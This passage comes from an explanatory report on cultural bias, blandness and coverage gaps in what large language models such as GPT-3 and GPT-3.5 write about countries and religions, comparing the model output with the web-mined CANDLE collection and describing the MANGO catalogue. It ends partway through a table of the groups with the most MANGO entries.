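# Cultural bias and coverage gaps in what large language models say about countries and religions

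## How a model's statements about a culture are produced and judged

Many people now use large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to learn how other people live. ChatGPT and similar assistants can answer questions about what Ethiopians eat during a fast or what a Hindu bride wears, and companies have built the same technology into search engines, teaching software and travel planners. The answers are better for some groups than for others. A model may describe one country's customs accurately and in detail, but describe another's in terms that would apply almost anywhere. A skewed portrayal of this kind is usually called cultural bias. A coverage gap is a group, or a part of a group's life, about which the model provides nothing specific.

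Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language, often study cultural bias and coverage gaps by collecting sentences from a model and judging them one at a time. The meaning of each judgment depends on how the model came to produce the sentence.

### Where the sentence comes from

A language model continues a text by computing a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the words "On New Year's Eve, many people in Japan eat", a good model gives a high probability to "soba" (buckwheat noodles), a lower one to "special" and almost none to "gravel". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each computed from all the text before it. Because the pick usually involves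 some chance, the same question can produce "soba" on one try and a less specific answer on the next.

The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on very large numbers of specialised chips. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, many of them from the internet. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Nobody marks the statements in the text as true or false, a point that OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes about pretraining in general. From a sentence about Japanese noodles, the model learns only which words tend to follow which.

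The model learns how people write about Japan, which is not quite the same as how people in Japan live. When thousands of pages describe a custom, its name becomes a likely continuation of text on the subject. The model still has to produce some next word when few pages describe the custom, so it may describe a New Year's party that could happen anywhere, or name a neighbouring country's custom. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that if nothing in the training allows a model to separate false statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure will make it produce some plausible false ones.

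Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. The later stages of training, called post-training, turn it into a usable one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, typically questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise outputs that people dislike. Post-training can change what a model produces about a country. An assistant trained to give polite and uncontroversial answers may well replace a crude cliché with a pleasantry. But post-training does not stop models from guessing because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, most of the tests that developers optimise for give more credit for a lucky guess than for an admission of ignorance.

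Post-training also seems to make answers more uniform. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which studies requests as simple as naming a tree, finds that the largest step towards uniformity occurs during supervised fine-tuning. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) traces most of the preferences that survive a rewording of the question to an earlier stage, pretraining. Neither paper is about culture, so they offer only a hint about where a bland sentence on a country might originate.

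A model's statement about a culture comes without a source. A sceptical reader can check the author, date and surrounding paragraphs of a web page about New Year's food, but a sentence from a model has none of these. Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, regard this as an inherent problem with any knowledge collection drawn from a language model, because nobody can look up the context of an assertion or filter out unreliable documents. Adding web search to a finished product may reduce the problem, since the product can then show the pages it retrieved, but the underlying model still has only the parameters it learned in training.

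### Plausible and distinctive

Nguyen and colleagues also define what is being judged, a cultural assertion, as a triple (s, F, sent), where s is the subject (a cultural group), F is a facet (an area of culture), and sent is a single sentence about that facet of the group's culture. Their facets for countries and religions are food, drinks, clothing, rituals and traditions. In one of their examples, the subject is East Asia, the facet is food, and the sentence is about tofu as a major ingredient. Facets may overlap, since a festive dish belongs to both food and traditions. The sentence must also be a generalisation, such as "Germans like their currywurst", rather than one traveller's account of eating a sausage in Berlin.

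A sentence about a group is plausible if people judge it to be generally true of that group. The word "generally" matters because a sentence about a hundred million people will have exceptions. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) gives the example of Chinese tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in the south of the country and salty in the north. "Tofu pudding in China is sweet" is therefore neither plainly right nor plainly wrong, so a scale of plausibility should have options between yes and no.

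Distinctiveness is whether the sentence sets the group apart from other groups. It cannot be read off the sentence alone, since it depends on what one could say about everybody else. Nguyen and colleagues turn the idea into a calculation, which they borrow from the way search engines weigh rare words. They first group sentences of similar meaning into clusters and hide the names of the countries, so that the comparison concerns only the custom. For a given cluster they then compute

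distinctiveness = (number of all sentences on the facet) ÷ (number of those sentences that mean roughly the same as this cluster),

where both counts run over all countries, and "roughly the same" means that a computed similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. Finally they take the logarithm and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 sentences about food. If 2,500 of them amount to "people here enjoy good food", the ratio for that idea is 4. If only 20 mention noodles on New Year's Eve, the ratio is 500. Human judges can answer the same question directly, by saying whether a sentence tells one country from another.

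In this report, a generic statement is one that is plausible but would fit most groups equally well. Nguyen and colleagues give the example "Chinese food is good", and *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) lists "This country is famous for its cuisine" as a bad example because it is too vague. Linguists use "generic" more broadly, for any sentence that generalises about a kind of thing, which includes the currywurst sentence.

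### Four sentences about Japan

The table sets out four invented sentences on one subject and much the same custom.

| Sentence | Generally true of Japan? | Sets Japan apart? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people in Japan eat buckwheat noodles on New Year's Eve. | Yes | Yes | True and specific |
| People in Japan enjoy special food at New Year. | Yes | No | True and generic |
| Families in Japan eat twelve grapes at midnight on New Year's Eve. | No, the custom is Spanish | It would set Japan apart from most countries if it were true | Specific and false |
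| The Japanese all eat buckwheat noodles on New Year's Eve, because they never break with tradition. | Not as worded, though many readers would let it pass | Yes | Stereotype |

Plausibility and distinctiveness vary independently. The noodle and special-food sentences are equally true and differ only in distinctiveness, while the noodle and grape sentences are about equally specific but differ in truth. "People in Japan never eat in company" is neither true nor distinctive, since it is just as false of everywhere else. The calculation above has no term for truth, so a made-up custom can score high. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ask their human judges about distinctiveness only for sentences they have not already rejected as untrue.

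The special-food sentence passes a test that checks only for truth. Such a test favours general sentences, because a general claim is at least as likely to be true as a specific claim that implies it. If many people in Japan eat buckwheat noodles on New Year's Eve, then many eat noodles that night, and many eat something. A speaker who wants only to avoid error should therefore keep making the claim more general until it cannot be wrong.

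*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) describes how speakers fall back on more general claims when their knowledge runs out. It draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers try to be as informative as the occasion requires and to assert only what they know. These aims conflict when a speaker knows little. Someone who has barely heard of the cyclist Allan Peiper may call him an Australian, a cyclist or, as a last resort, a person. This is honest in a human speaker, but a model's bland sentence about a country should not be read the same way, because it may simply be the most probable string of words. The models examined in the paper, an older family of base models, mostly produced something specific even when given unfamiliar names.

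The stereotype in the last row is harder to catch than either the blandness or the error. A stereotype treats a real or supposed trait as true of all members of a group. This one starts from a real custom, changes "many" to "all", and adds a remark about national character. According to Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, such a sentence presents the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and makes the trait a mark of belonging. It implies that a family in Osaka that orders pizza on 31 December is somewhat less Japanese. Corvi and colleagues count flattering and neutral stereotypes as well as insulting ones.

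A stereotype could score well on both distinctiveness and plausibility. Distinctiveness scores are higher when a statement separates one group from others, which is partly what a stereotype does. A hurried judge may also mark a stereotype as plausible because they recognise a detail in it, such as noodles. Detecting stereotypes therefore requires a separate question about words like "all" and "never", and about what the sentence implies for people who do not fit it.

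Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, go further and argue that facts gathered from writing about cultures can only ever be stereotypes. They use "stereotype" in the linguist William Labov's sense, to mean a habit that people notice and comment on. For example, many people know that speakers in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", and they could go on believing it after Midwesterners had stopped. Text about a culture records this second-hand knowledge, so it reflects the outlook of whoever wrote it, who may be a newcomer posting about culture shock. The conclusion is too strong for the narrower sense of "stereotype" used here, because the noodle sentence describes something widely remarked upon and is still fair. But the paper does identify a real limit, which is that habits so ordinary that nobody writes about them will be missing from the text, and a model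 trained on it has little chance of producing them.

### False, empty and missing

A model's description of a culture can be false, true but uninformative, or missing, and each failure calls for a different measurement. Plausibility ratings should reveal false descriptions, but uninformative ones show up only when someone compares them with what the model produces about other groups.

Average quality ratings miss omissions because only statements that exist can be rated. A model that produces ten excellent sentences about Japan and none about Chad still has an excellent average. Coverage measures how many groups, facets and practices a model or a collection describes specifically. Ten sentences about kimonos add little to the coverage of Japan because they all describe the same facet. Coverage has both breadth and depth, as Zhou and colleagues note, and projects tend to trade one for the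 other.

Whether an omission counts as a fault depends on what the output was expected to include. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as the de-emphasis of a target in some output, relative to an alternative output that would do less to repeat an undesirable social or historical pattern, given the knowledge that the output ought to reflect. For example, a model asked for ten New Year customs from around the world might list none from Africa. The target is African customs, the alternative is a list that includes a few of them, and the pattern is the long habit of leaving Africa out of accounts of world culture. The expected knowledge helps decide whether an omission is a fault. Leaving out African customs would be fine if the request were for Japanese ones. But people expect a general-purpose assistant to know about customs described mainly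 in languages other than English, so a shortage of English text does not excuse their absence from a worldwide list.

*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes erasure by omission, where a culture does not appear at all, from erasure by simplification, where it appears in only one dimension. For example, a model may mention a country only in connection with its temples. Each sentence may be true and distinctive, but checking those sentences will not reveal which other aspects of the country the model leaves out.

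Fixing one fault can easily make another worse. A model pushed to avoid errors tends to make generic statements, while one pushed to be specific is more likely to invent details or repeat stereotypes. A model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure avoids both problems but gives the reader no information. A single score for cultural quality would not show which of these had happened.

These faults matter partly because of representational harm, which is harm done to a group by how it is portrayed or by leaving it out, rather than by denying its members a loan or job. Corvi and colleagues define the harm as the strengthening of an unjust ranking of social groups, and treat the model's sentence as the behaviour that causes it. Counting bad sentences therefore gives evidence of a risk of harm but does not measure the harm itself.

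### Why countries and religions

Researchers have to choose a subject for each cultural assertion, and countries are convenient. Public databases list countries with their alternative names, and English has a word for the inhabitants of most of them, so a program can find sentences about Colombians as easily as sentences about Colombia. Religions also have words for their members, such as "Buddhists" and "Muslims", and they group people across borders. Ethnicity would be a natural third choice, but Qadri and colleagues, who chose cities for their own work, observe that different parts of the world record it differently or not at all.

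Research on culture in large language models has mostly proceeded without a theory of culture. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of this research, found no paper that explicitly defined the word. Researchers use stand-ins instead. In the later survey *CultureMINE* (2026), the main stand-in is language in 72.8% of papers, a country or region in 22.2%, and something else in the remaining 5%.

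Anthropologists have long objected to treating nations as cultures. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) restates their argument that states are political constructions, that colonial history and migration have shaped their borders, and that a label such as "Indian" covers many languages, faiths and regional ways of life. A sentence that judges accept as generally true of India may describe only the part of India that people write about most. AlKhamissi and colleagues would still keep the nation as one layer among several, and *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) similarly calls such stand-ins for culture partial windows. Keeping these labels seems right for this report because people do ask assistants about "Japan" and "Islam", and the answers can be wrong, empty or missing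 at that level, even though the labels hide differences within each group.

The choice of countries is uneven. Among the 50 papers in *CultureMINE* that used geography and compared at most ten groups, around half included the United States and India, and 70 of the 79 groups appeared in five papers or fewer.

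## GPT-3's sentences about 196 countries and 14 religions

In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020, for sentences about 196 countries and 14 religions. They compared its answers with CANDLE, a collection of cultural assertions that they had filtered from web pages, and published the results in 2023. GPT-3 is now many generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to current assistants. The experiment is still worth examining in detail because its raters judged truth and distinctiveness separately and because later projects have built on CANDLE.

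The paper opens with a GPT-3 chatbot talking to a user in China. The chatbot replies fluently but doesn't take the user's location into account. People in China view dragons positively and, according to Nguyen and colleagues, can hardly find an espresso, though espresso is easy to find in Shanghai. When the team added CANDLE statements about East Asia to the chatbot's instructions, its replies suited the setting better.

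### What GPT-3 had to write

In each request, the team asked GPT-3 for 20 short sentences about notable food culture, drinking culture, clothing habits, rituals or traditions in one country or religion. Covering these five facets for 210 groups took 1,050 requests. The team ran each request ten times, with some randomness in GPT-3's choice of words, for up to 210,000 sentences in total. Removing duplicates left 188,061, or about 179 for each combination of group and facet.

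This spread is even because the prompts required GPT-3 to write roughly as much about clothing in Chad as about clothing in Italy, with little room to answer that there was not much to tell. They also didn't require anything distinctive, so a national love of football counts as "notable" just as much as a dish eaten in only one country.

### CANDLE's six steps

CANDLE drew its statements from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web pages gathered in April 2019. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) explains that C4 includes only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be in English, and excludes any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. CANDLE's statements about Thailand therefore come from English-language pages.

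Nguyen and colleagues started with 365 million pages, or about eight billion sentences. The counts below are for food in the 196 countries.

1. The program searched for sentences that name a country, one of its alternative names or its inhabitants. About 300 million sentences remained.
2. Hand-written grammar rules removed personal stories and other sentences that do not generalise, which left 13 million. The team borrowed the rules from an earlier project and had to relax some of them. One rule rejected sentences that begin with "the", and would have deleted a sentence about the Chinese using chopsticks. Another rejected sentences that name a person, which would have removed the Buddha and Jesus from the religious material.
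3. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another sorted the remainder by facet. For each sentence it estimated the probability that "This text is about food" follows. The program kept the sentence if that probability was at least 0.5, and if no off-topic label, such as politics or business, scored above 0.3. This left 769,000 sentences.
4. The program grouped sentences of similar meaning about the same country into some 42,000 clusters. A smaller GPT-3 model then wrote a one-sentence summary of each of the larger clusters.
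5. The program picked out the main concepts of each cluster, meaning words or short phrases that occur in more than 60% of its sentences, so that people could browse by concept.
6. It scored and ranked the clusters, kept at most 500 for each country and facet, and applied about 200 hand-written patterns to remove junk. The patterns catch restaurant advertisements and animals named after places, such as German shepherds. About 8,800 clusters survived.

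GPT-3's sentences went through no comparable selection. GPT-3 also wrote the final wording of CANDLE's statements, in step 4, so the experiment compares two sets of machine-written sentences that differ in where their content came from and how much of it the team discarded.

### Scoring distinctiveness

Step 6 calculates distinctiveness, as introduced earlier, by dividing the number of sentences on a facet by the number that express roughly the same idea. To find these, the program compares cluster summaries and treats two clusters as expressing the same idea if their similarity is at least 0.8.

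Suppose the 20 sentences on New Year's Eve noodles in the earlier collection of 10,000 sentences about food form a Japanese cluster of 12 and another country's cluster of eight, with a similarity of 0.85. A third cluster, about noodles at birthdays, does not count because its similarity is only 0.7. The ratio is 10,000 ÷ (12 + 8) = 500, and its natural logarithm is 6.21.

The last step rescales the logarithms so that the most common idea gets 0 and the rarest gets 1. Suppose the most common idea is "people here enjoy good food", whose ratio of 4 has a logarithm of 1.39. The rarest idea belongs to a single cluster of three sentences, with a ratio of 3,333 and a logarithm of 8.11. The noodles then get (6.21 − 1.39) ÷ (8.11 − 1.39), or about 0.72. Without the logarithm they would get only 0.15, because a few very rare ideas have much larger ratios.

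Distinctiveness is only one of four equally weighted measures averaged into a cluster's final score. The others are the cluster's size, the share of nouns in its summary, and how confidently the program assigned its sentences to the facet. A bland statement can therefore outscore a distinctive one. If the noodle cluster scores 0.05 for size, 0.72 for distinctiveness, 0.40 for nouns and 0.90 for confidence, its average is 0.52. A large cluster about good Japanese food might score 1.00, 0, 0.30 and 0.90 on the same measures, which averages 0.55.

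Bland statements did survive. Nguyen and colleagues give "German beer is good" as an example of a correct but overly generic result, and *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* reports, from a reading of the collection, that "Canadian whisky is made in Canada" was typical of many trivial entries. This matters to anyone who filters by the combined score. In *GD-COMET*, Bhatia and Shwartz (2023) trained a model on the 770,000 CANDLE sentences with a combined score above 0.5, and described that threshold as selecting highly distinctive sentences. About 70% of the collection passed, and the invented sentence about good Japanese food would have passed too. The project's website, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *What is Candle?*, lists the separate scores next to each cluster, so users can look at distinctiveness alone.

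Gaps in coverage can also make a custom seem more distinctive than it is. If ten countries share a custom but English-language websites describe it in only one of them, the custom looks unique to that country.

A newer formula replaces counts with a language model's estimates. Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *Conceptual Cultural Index*, ask a model how common a practice is in each of several countries, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then compute

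index = (estimate for the target country) − (average estimate for the other countries).

If the model scores New Year's Eve noodles at 0.9 for Japan and 0.1 on average elsewhere, the index is 0.8. Eating special food at New Year might score 0.95 everywhere, for an index of 0. Unlike CANDLE's formula, the index is low for a made-up Japanese custom, as long as the model also scores it low for Japan. The user chooses the comparison countries, so a custom that Japan shares with Korea can have a high index when compared with Brazil but a low one when compared with Korea. Ohashi and Iyatomi tested the index on 200 sentences about Japanese culture and 200 general ones. With three of five models, it separated the two kinds clearly better than asking the model directly for a specificity score, and with the other two the methods did about equally well. The model's errors about the countries carry over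 into the index, which is a weakness because such tests are often meant to examine the model's knowledge of countries.

### Where the web collection is thin

CANDLE's coverage is much less even than GPT-3's output. The table gives the number of sentences behind CANDLE's clusters. "Places" are 272 countries, continents, world regions and US states.

| Facet | Sentences about places | Share | Sentences about 14 religions | Share |
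|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 240,459 | 35% | 9,750 | 4% |
| Drinks | 95,394 | 14% | 3,079 | 1% |
| Clothing | 14,170 | 2% | 1,695 | 1% |
| Rituals | 116,839 | 17% | 74,651 | 34% |
| Traditions | 214,931 | 32% | 68,202 | 31% |
| Other | – | – | 60,483 | 28% |

CANDLE has an obvious gap in clothing, with an average of fewer than five clothing clusters per place, compared with 48 for food. A few famous countries probably account for many of the clothing clusters, so some places must have almost none.

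It is less clear that this misrepresents anyone. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey that asked people from nine countries what was most important in their own culture. Clothing and style made up 1.5% of the things they mentioned, and food 7%. By that standard, CANDLE has about the right share of clothing and far too much food. But clothing's share varied by country, and was 6% in Indonesia and zero in Brazil. People who ask what a bride wears also need an answer, even if clothing ranks low in a survey.

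Two thirds of the sentences about religions concern rituals and traditions, while food and drink together make up 6%. That seems low, since fasts, forbidden foods and festive meals matter a great deal in many religions. However, religions have about as many food clusters per group as places do, at 49 each, so the imbalance comes more from the abundance of writing on ritual than from a shortage on food. Still, 49 is modest, given that the average place in the comparison is far smaller than Islam or Christianity.

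Nguyen and colleagues do not break these numbers down by religion, but C4 leans heavily towards Christianity. Willison (2023) describes on his blog a Washington Post analysis of the websites in C4. Of the 20 highest-ranked religious sites, 14 were Christian, two were Jewish and one was Muslim. None was specifically Hindu or Buddhist. This list leaves out the many smaller sites, and Christian sites can contain material about other faiths, though often from an outsider's point of view.

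Coverage of countries is just as uneven. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* kept only countries with at least 500 CANDLE assertions, which left 22, including England, Scotland and the United Kingdom as separate entries. Egypt was the only African country of these, and none were in South America. Bhatia and Shwartz also warn that CANDLE may underrepresent some cultures and stereotype others.

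### What the raters found

To compare the two sources, Nguyen and colleagues took 100 sentences about countries from each source for every facet. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site whose workers come mostly from the United States and India, rated each sentence for plausibility, distinctiveness and commonality, which is whether they had heard the statement before. For each of these, they answered 0 for no, 1 for unclear or 2 for yes.

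| | GPT-3 | CANDLE |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Commonality | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Distinctiveness | 0.73 | 0.89 |

GPT-3 and CANDLE scored about the same on truth. GPT-3 trailed slightly on commonality and by more on distinctiveness, which measures whether a sentence distinguishes one country from another. GPT-3's sentences were slightly longer than CANDLE's, so brevity does not explain the result. Neither source did well on distinctiveness, with both averages below the score for "unclear".

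Nguyen and colleagues report no significance test for these figures, but a rough calculation suggests that the gap of 0.16 in distinctiveness is more than sampling error. Even if every sentence had scored either 0 or 2, which would give the widest possible scatter, a gap of that size between two samples of 400 to 500 sentences would be more than twice its standard error. The gap of 0.09 in commonality does not pass the same test. Agreement between raters was low, at about 0.25 for plausibility and distinctiveness on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement makes a real difference harder to see, but it would not by itself favour CANDLE.

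The samples are a bigger worry. If the team drew sentences at random from each source, GPT-3's sample contained as much about Chad as about Italy, while CANDLE's was mostly about countries with a large presence on English-language websites. Specific statements are easier to find for those countries, so some of the gap may be due to which countries the sentences described.

Selection and rewriting also mattered. In a separate round of ratings on five much-discussed countries, CANDLE's original web sentences scored 0.76 for distinctiveness and its summaries scored 1.03. The first figure is close to GPT-3's 0.73, although the rounds covered different countries. An ordinary web sentence about a country may be about as bland as one of GPT-3's, in which case much of CANDLE's lead comes from clustering and filtering. Three older collections, two mined from online questions and one written by crowdworkers,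 scored between 0.21 and 0.31 in the five-country round, so GPT-3's sentences were fairly specific by comparison.

Scores from different rounds of rating are hard to compare. CANDLE's sentences about countries averaged 0.89 for distinctiveness in the first round and 1.11 in the second, which is reported in the paper's appendix. That difference is larger than the gap between CANDLE and GPT-3. One likely reason for it is that raters in the second round skipped sentences that did not belong to the facet. Food was the least distinctive facet in that round, at 0.97, even though it has the most sentences.

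The appendix also has ratings for religions, but only for CANDLE. Its sentences about religions scored 1.51 for plausibility and 1.22 for distinctiveness, compared with 1.52 and 1.03 for places. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that religions differ more from each other than countries do, since neighbouring countries share many customs. The rater also has only 13 other religions to consider, compared with nearly 200 other countries. The paper has no ratings of the roughly 12,500 sentences GPT-3 wrote about religions, so the well-known finding that GPT-3's cultural statements are overly general is based only on countries.

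### Two lists about Chinese clothing

Nguyen and colleagues give five example sentences each from GPT-3 and CANDLE about clothing in China. GPT-3's sentences are about jeans and T-shirts, the importance of shoes, cute outfits for children, dresses for girls and shorts for boys, and coats and scarves in winter. CANDLE's are about red for brides, white for mourners, new clothes at New Year, colourful opera costumes, and the rule in ancient China that only the emperor could wear yellow.

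GPT-3's sentences about China are probably all true, but they would be just as true of Canada. One begins "Chinese people also like to wear modern clothes", which hardly anyone would write about Canadians, because the "also" makes sense only to a reader who expects something else, such as traditional robes.

CANDLE's list is much more informative, but it covers only clothing for weddings, funerals, a festival, theatre and a former imperial court. GPT-3's dull list better describes what people in China wear on most days. Everyday clothes have become similar across much of the world, so a method that rewards distinctiveness will favour special occasions and the past. A distinctive custom also need not be unique to one country. Many Indian brides wear red, and white is a colour of mourning in several Asian countries.

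The paper presents these lists as anecdotal evidence and does not explain how the team picked them. They give examples of the sentences behind the averages but do not show how common such sentences are.

### Guess the country

Nguyen and colleagues also tested distinctiveness with a guessing game that used no human raters. They gave GPT-3 five sentences on one facet of a country's culture, with the country's name blanked out, and asked it to name the country. They chose 100 countries at random and played one round per facet with each source. The table shows the percentage of countries that GPT-3 named correctly.

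| Facet | GPT-3's sentences | CANDLE's sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 63 | 85 | +22 |
| Drinks | 30 | 74 | +44 |
| Clothing | 44 | 62 | +18 |
| Rituals | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Traditions | 84 | 80 | −4 |
| Average | 58.2 | 75.4 | +17.2 |

The drinks round accounts for half of CANDLE's average lead. Without it, the lead shrinks to 10.5 points. GPT-3's sentences did slightly better on traditions, but a difference of four countries in 100 could easily be chance. A model asked about a country's traditions may name its national festivals, while a model asked about its drinks can produce 20 sentences about beer, tea and coffee.

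CANDLE did worst in the round on clothing, the topic on which it has the fewest statements. Some of the 100 countries may have had fewer than five clothing statements to show, and the paper does not explain how the team handled them.

The choice of the five sentences gave CANDLE an advantage. CANDLE's five had the highest combined scores, and half of that score rewards distinctiveness and a high share of nouns. GPT-3's five were its most frequent sentences, which tend to be predictable. Exact repeats were also rare, since 188,061 of the at most 210,000 sentences were different. If the team counted exact repeats, the GPT-3 sentences used in the game were whatever stock phrases it happened to repeat word for word.

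A fairer version of the game would rank both sources by the same formula, or draw five sentences at random from each. Nguyen and colleagues report neither, so the 17-point difference reflects both the quality of the sentences and the quality of the ranking. The human ratings avoid this flaw because they used samples instead of the top-ranked sentences, and CANDLE had a modest lead in them. The game used the same 100 countries for both sources, so the main objection to the ratings does not apply to it. Because the two tests have different flaws and their results both favour CANDLE, it is reasonable to conclude that GPT-3's sentences were less distinctive, but any exact figure for the difference is doubtful.

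As a player, GPT-3 recognised three quarters of the countries from CANDLE's sentences, so it must have learned to connect many of these customs with the right country. But it mentioned too few of them when asked for notable facts. Some of its blandness was therefore a failure to produce what it had learned.

Later work on other models suggests the same thing. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, researchers strengthened internal signals associated with a country while Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, was writing. Two language models judged the steered text richer in rare cultural detail than text from an ordinary prompt naming the country in 53% of comparisons, and poorer in 17%. The benefit varied by country, and recognising a custom is easier than recalling it, so missing knowledge surely accounts for some of the blandness too.

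### The quiz

In the last test, GPT-3 answered 500 multiple-choice questions from online quizzes about culture, such as which colour is appropriate at a Hindu funeral. It got 77.0% of them right without help, 75.4% when given the two most relevant sentences from its own collection, and 81.4% when given the two most relevant CANDLE statements.

GPT-3 answered 22 more of the 500 questions correctly with CANDLE's statements and eight fewer with its own sentences. The drop of eight is probably noise. Even excellent sentences of its own would not have helped, since they would contain only what the model could already produce.

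The gain from CANDLE came mostly from questions about traditions, where accuracy rose from 72.4% to 79.6%, and rituals, where it rose from 87.4% to 92.6%. GPT-3 already got 92% of the food and drink questions right, and neither source made much difference there. The quiz had no questions on clothing, and a quarter of it was about behaviour, which the team had never asked GPT-3 to write about. The quiz measures whether a statement helps to answer a question. This is related to distinctiveness, but it also depends on whether the collection covers what quiz writers tend to ask about.

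### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole design with a newer model. Three of the same researchers came closest in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum, 2024). Their raters compared CANDLE with statements from GPT-3.5, and this time judged the model's statements more culturally relevant. The raters did not judge distinctiveness, and the researchers did not repeat the guessing game.

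Studies of newer models have tested related abilities. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku describe nine countries, and recorded which facets each description mentioned. The three models misjudged the facets in nearly the same way, with their errors correlated above 0.97. But this method counts both "Brazil has delicious food" and a paragraph on feijoada as a mention of food, so it cannot detect blandness. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, also found signs that current language models encode cultures unevenly.

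*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 recent models can tell how widely a social norm applies. When the researchers asked about four candidate countries one at a time, Llama 4 Maverick attributed a third of the country-specific norms to at least one wrong country. A model that makes this mistake will have trouble judging whether its own sentence is distinctive. Because the test supplies the norms, it resembles the player's side of the guessing game and shows little about what the models would write unprompted.

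By 2026, researchers were using a language model to make up for CANDLE's blandness. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* combined 100 CANDLE statements for each of the 22 countries with 100 more from GPT-4.1. The prompt was far more demanding than the one given to GPT-3. It ruled out clichés and well-known facts, and asked for unwritten rules, regional variations and lesser-known customs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the new statements for accuracy, and the final set contained 4,334 of a possible 4,400. The paper reports no human ratings of the statements' distinctiveness and no test of GPT-4.1 with the old prompt, so it is unclear how much of any improvement came from the newer model and how much from the new prompt.

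## A catalogue of 167,000 cultural statements drawn from GPT-3.5

The GPT-3.5 statements that raters found more culturally relevant than CANDLE's came from a catalogue called MANGO. Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) explain how they built it in *Multi-Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Distillation*, an earlier version of their paper on intercultural dialogues. They stopped searching web pages and took every statement from GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT. The catalogue has 167,396 entries, nearly three times as many as CANDLE, and cost $112 and took less than five hours to produce. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but MANGO is still a useful record of what a model wrote about the world's cultures when prompted for differences between them.

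### Tipping in Japan, step by step

MANGO's cultural assertions use a concept instead of a facet, as in "tipping; Japan; not a common practice". Concepts range from chopsticks to personal space.

The team used two kinds of prompt because there are far too many pairs of concept and group to ask GPT-3.5 about each one, and some pairs make no sense. One kind named a concept and had the model supply the groups, while the other named a group and had the model supply the concepts. In the paper's worked example, the entry on tipping starts from a prompt that names only Japan.

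Every prompt also contained five examples, drawn at random from ten that people had written. Each example gave two contrasting views of one thing. In one, bread is dark in Germany and fluffy in Indonesia. In another, windows in northern countries keep heat in, while those in tropical countries keep it out. The instructions were to give "significantly different common sense" about the concept in different cultures. GPT-3.5 answered the Japan prompt by stating that tipping is not common in Japan but is common and expected in the American service industry.

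The team ran each prompt five times, with considerable randomness in word choice. They began with 286 places and religions from CANDLE and 19,940 concepts from CANDLE and ConceptNet, an older collection of everyday facts. The answers included 10,510 new groups, so the team asked about those too. This produced 11,256 new concepts, which they used in another round of prompts. In total, GPT-3.5 wrote 581,563 different assertions, about four fifths of them in response to prompts about concepts.

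Simple filters then removed 13% of these. An assertion had to be a single sentence of 2 to 25 words, and the group's name could not contain any term on a list that included "other", "some", "many", "parts of" and "and". The list was meant to catch vague names such as "Other cultures". It would also reject "parts of southern India", where the qualification makes the claim more accurate, and "Bosnia and Herzegovina", unless the team made an exception.

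Next, a program grouped similar concepts, such as "tipping", "leaving tip" and "tipping at restaurants", and similar group names, such as "Japan", "Japanese" and "Japanese culture". For each combination of concept and group, it then clustered assertions that meant much the same. The cluster on tipping in Japan has four wordings. "Not a common practice" appeared five times, a version adding that tipping may seem rude appeared twice, and two longer versions appeared once each. Finally, GPT-3.5 summarised the cluster in one sentence, describing tipping as uncommon in Japan and adding that it "can be considered rude or impolite". The entry has a frequency of nine, and MANGO ranks its entries by frequency.

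The frequency can mislead because only four of the nine assertions mention rudeness, though the summary applies it to the whole cluster. All nine also come from GPT-3.5, whereas the sentences in a CANDLE cluster come from web pages by many different people. Repetition shows that GPT-3.5 was likely to produce a claim, which is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent writers.

### Eleven thousand names

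The table shows the three groups of each kind with the most entries.

| Kind of group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States, 9,097 | Japan, 4,597 | India, 3,670 |
| Regions | Western countries, 5,788 | Eastern countries, 1,849 | Middle Eastern countries, 1,059 |
| Religions | Christianity, 142 | Islamic countries, 121 | Hinduism, 106 |
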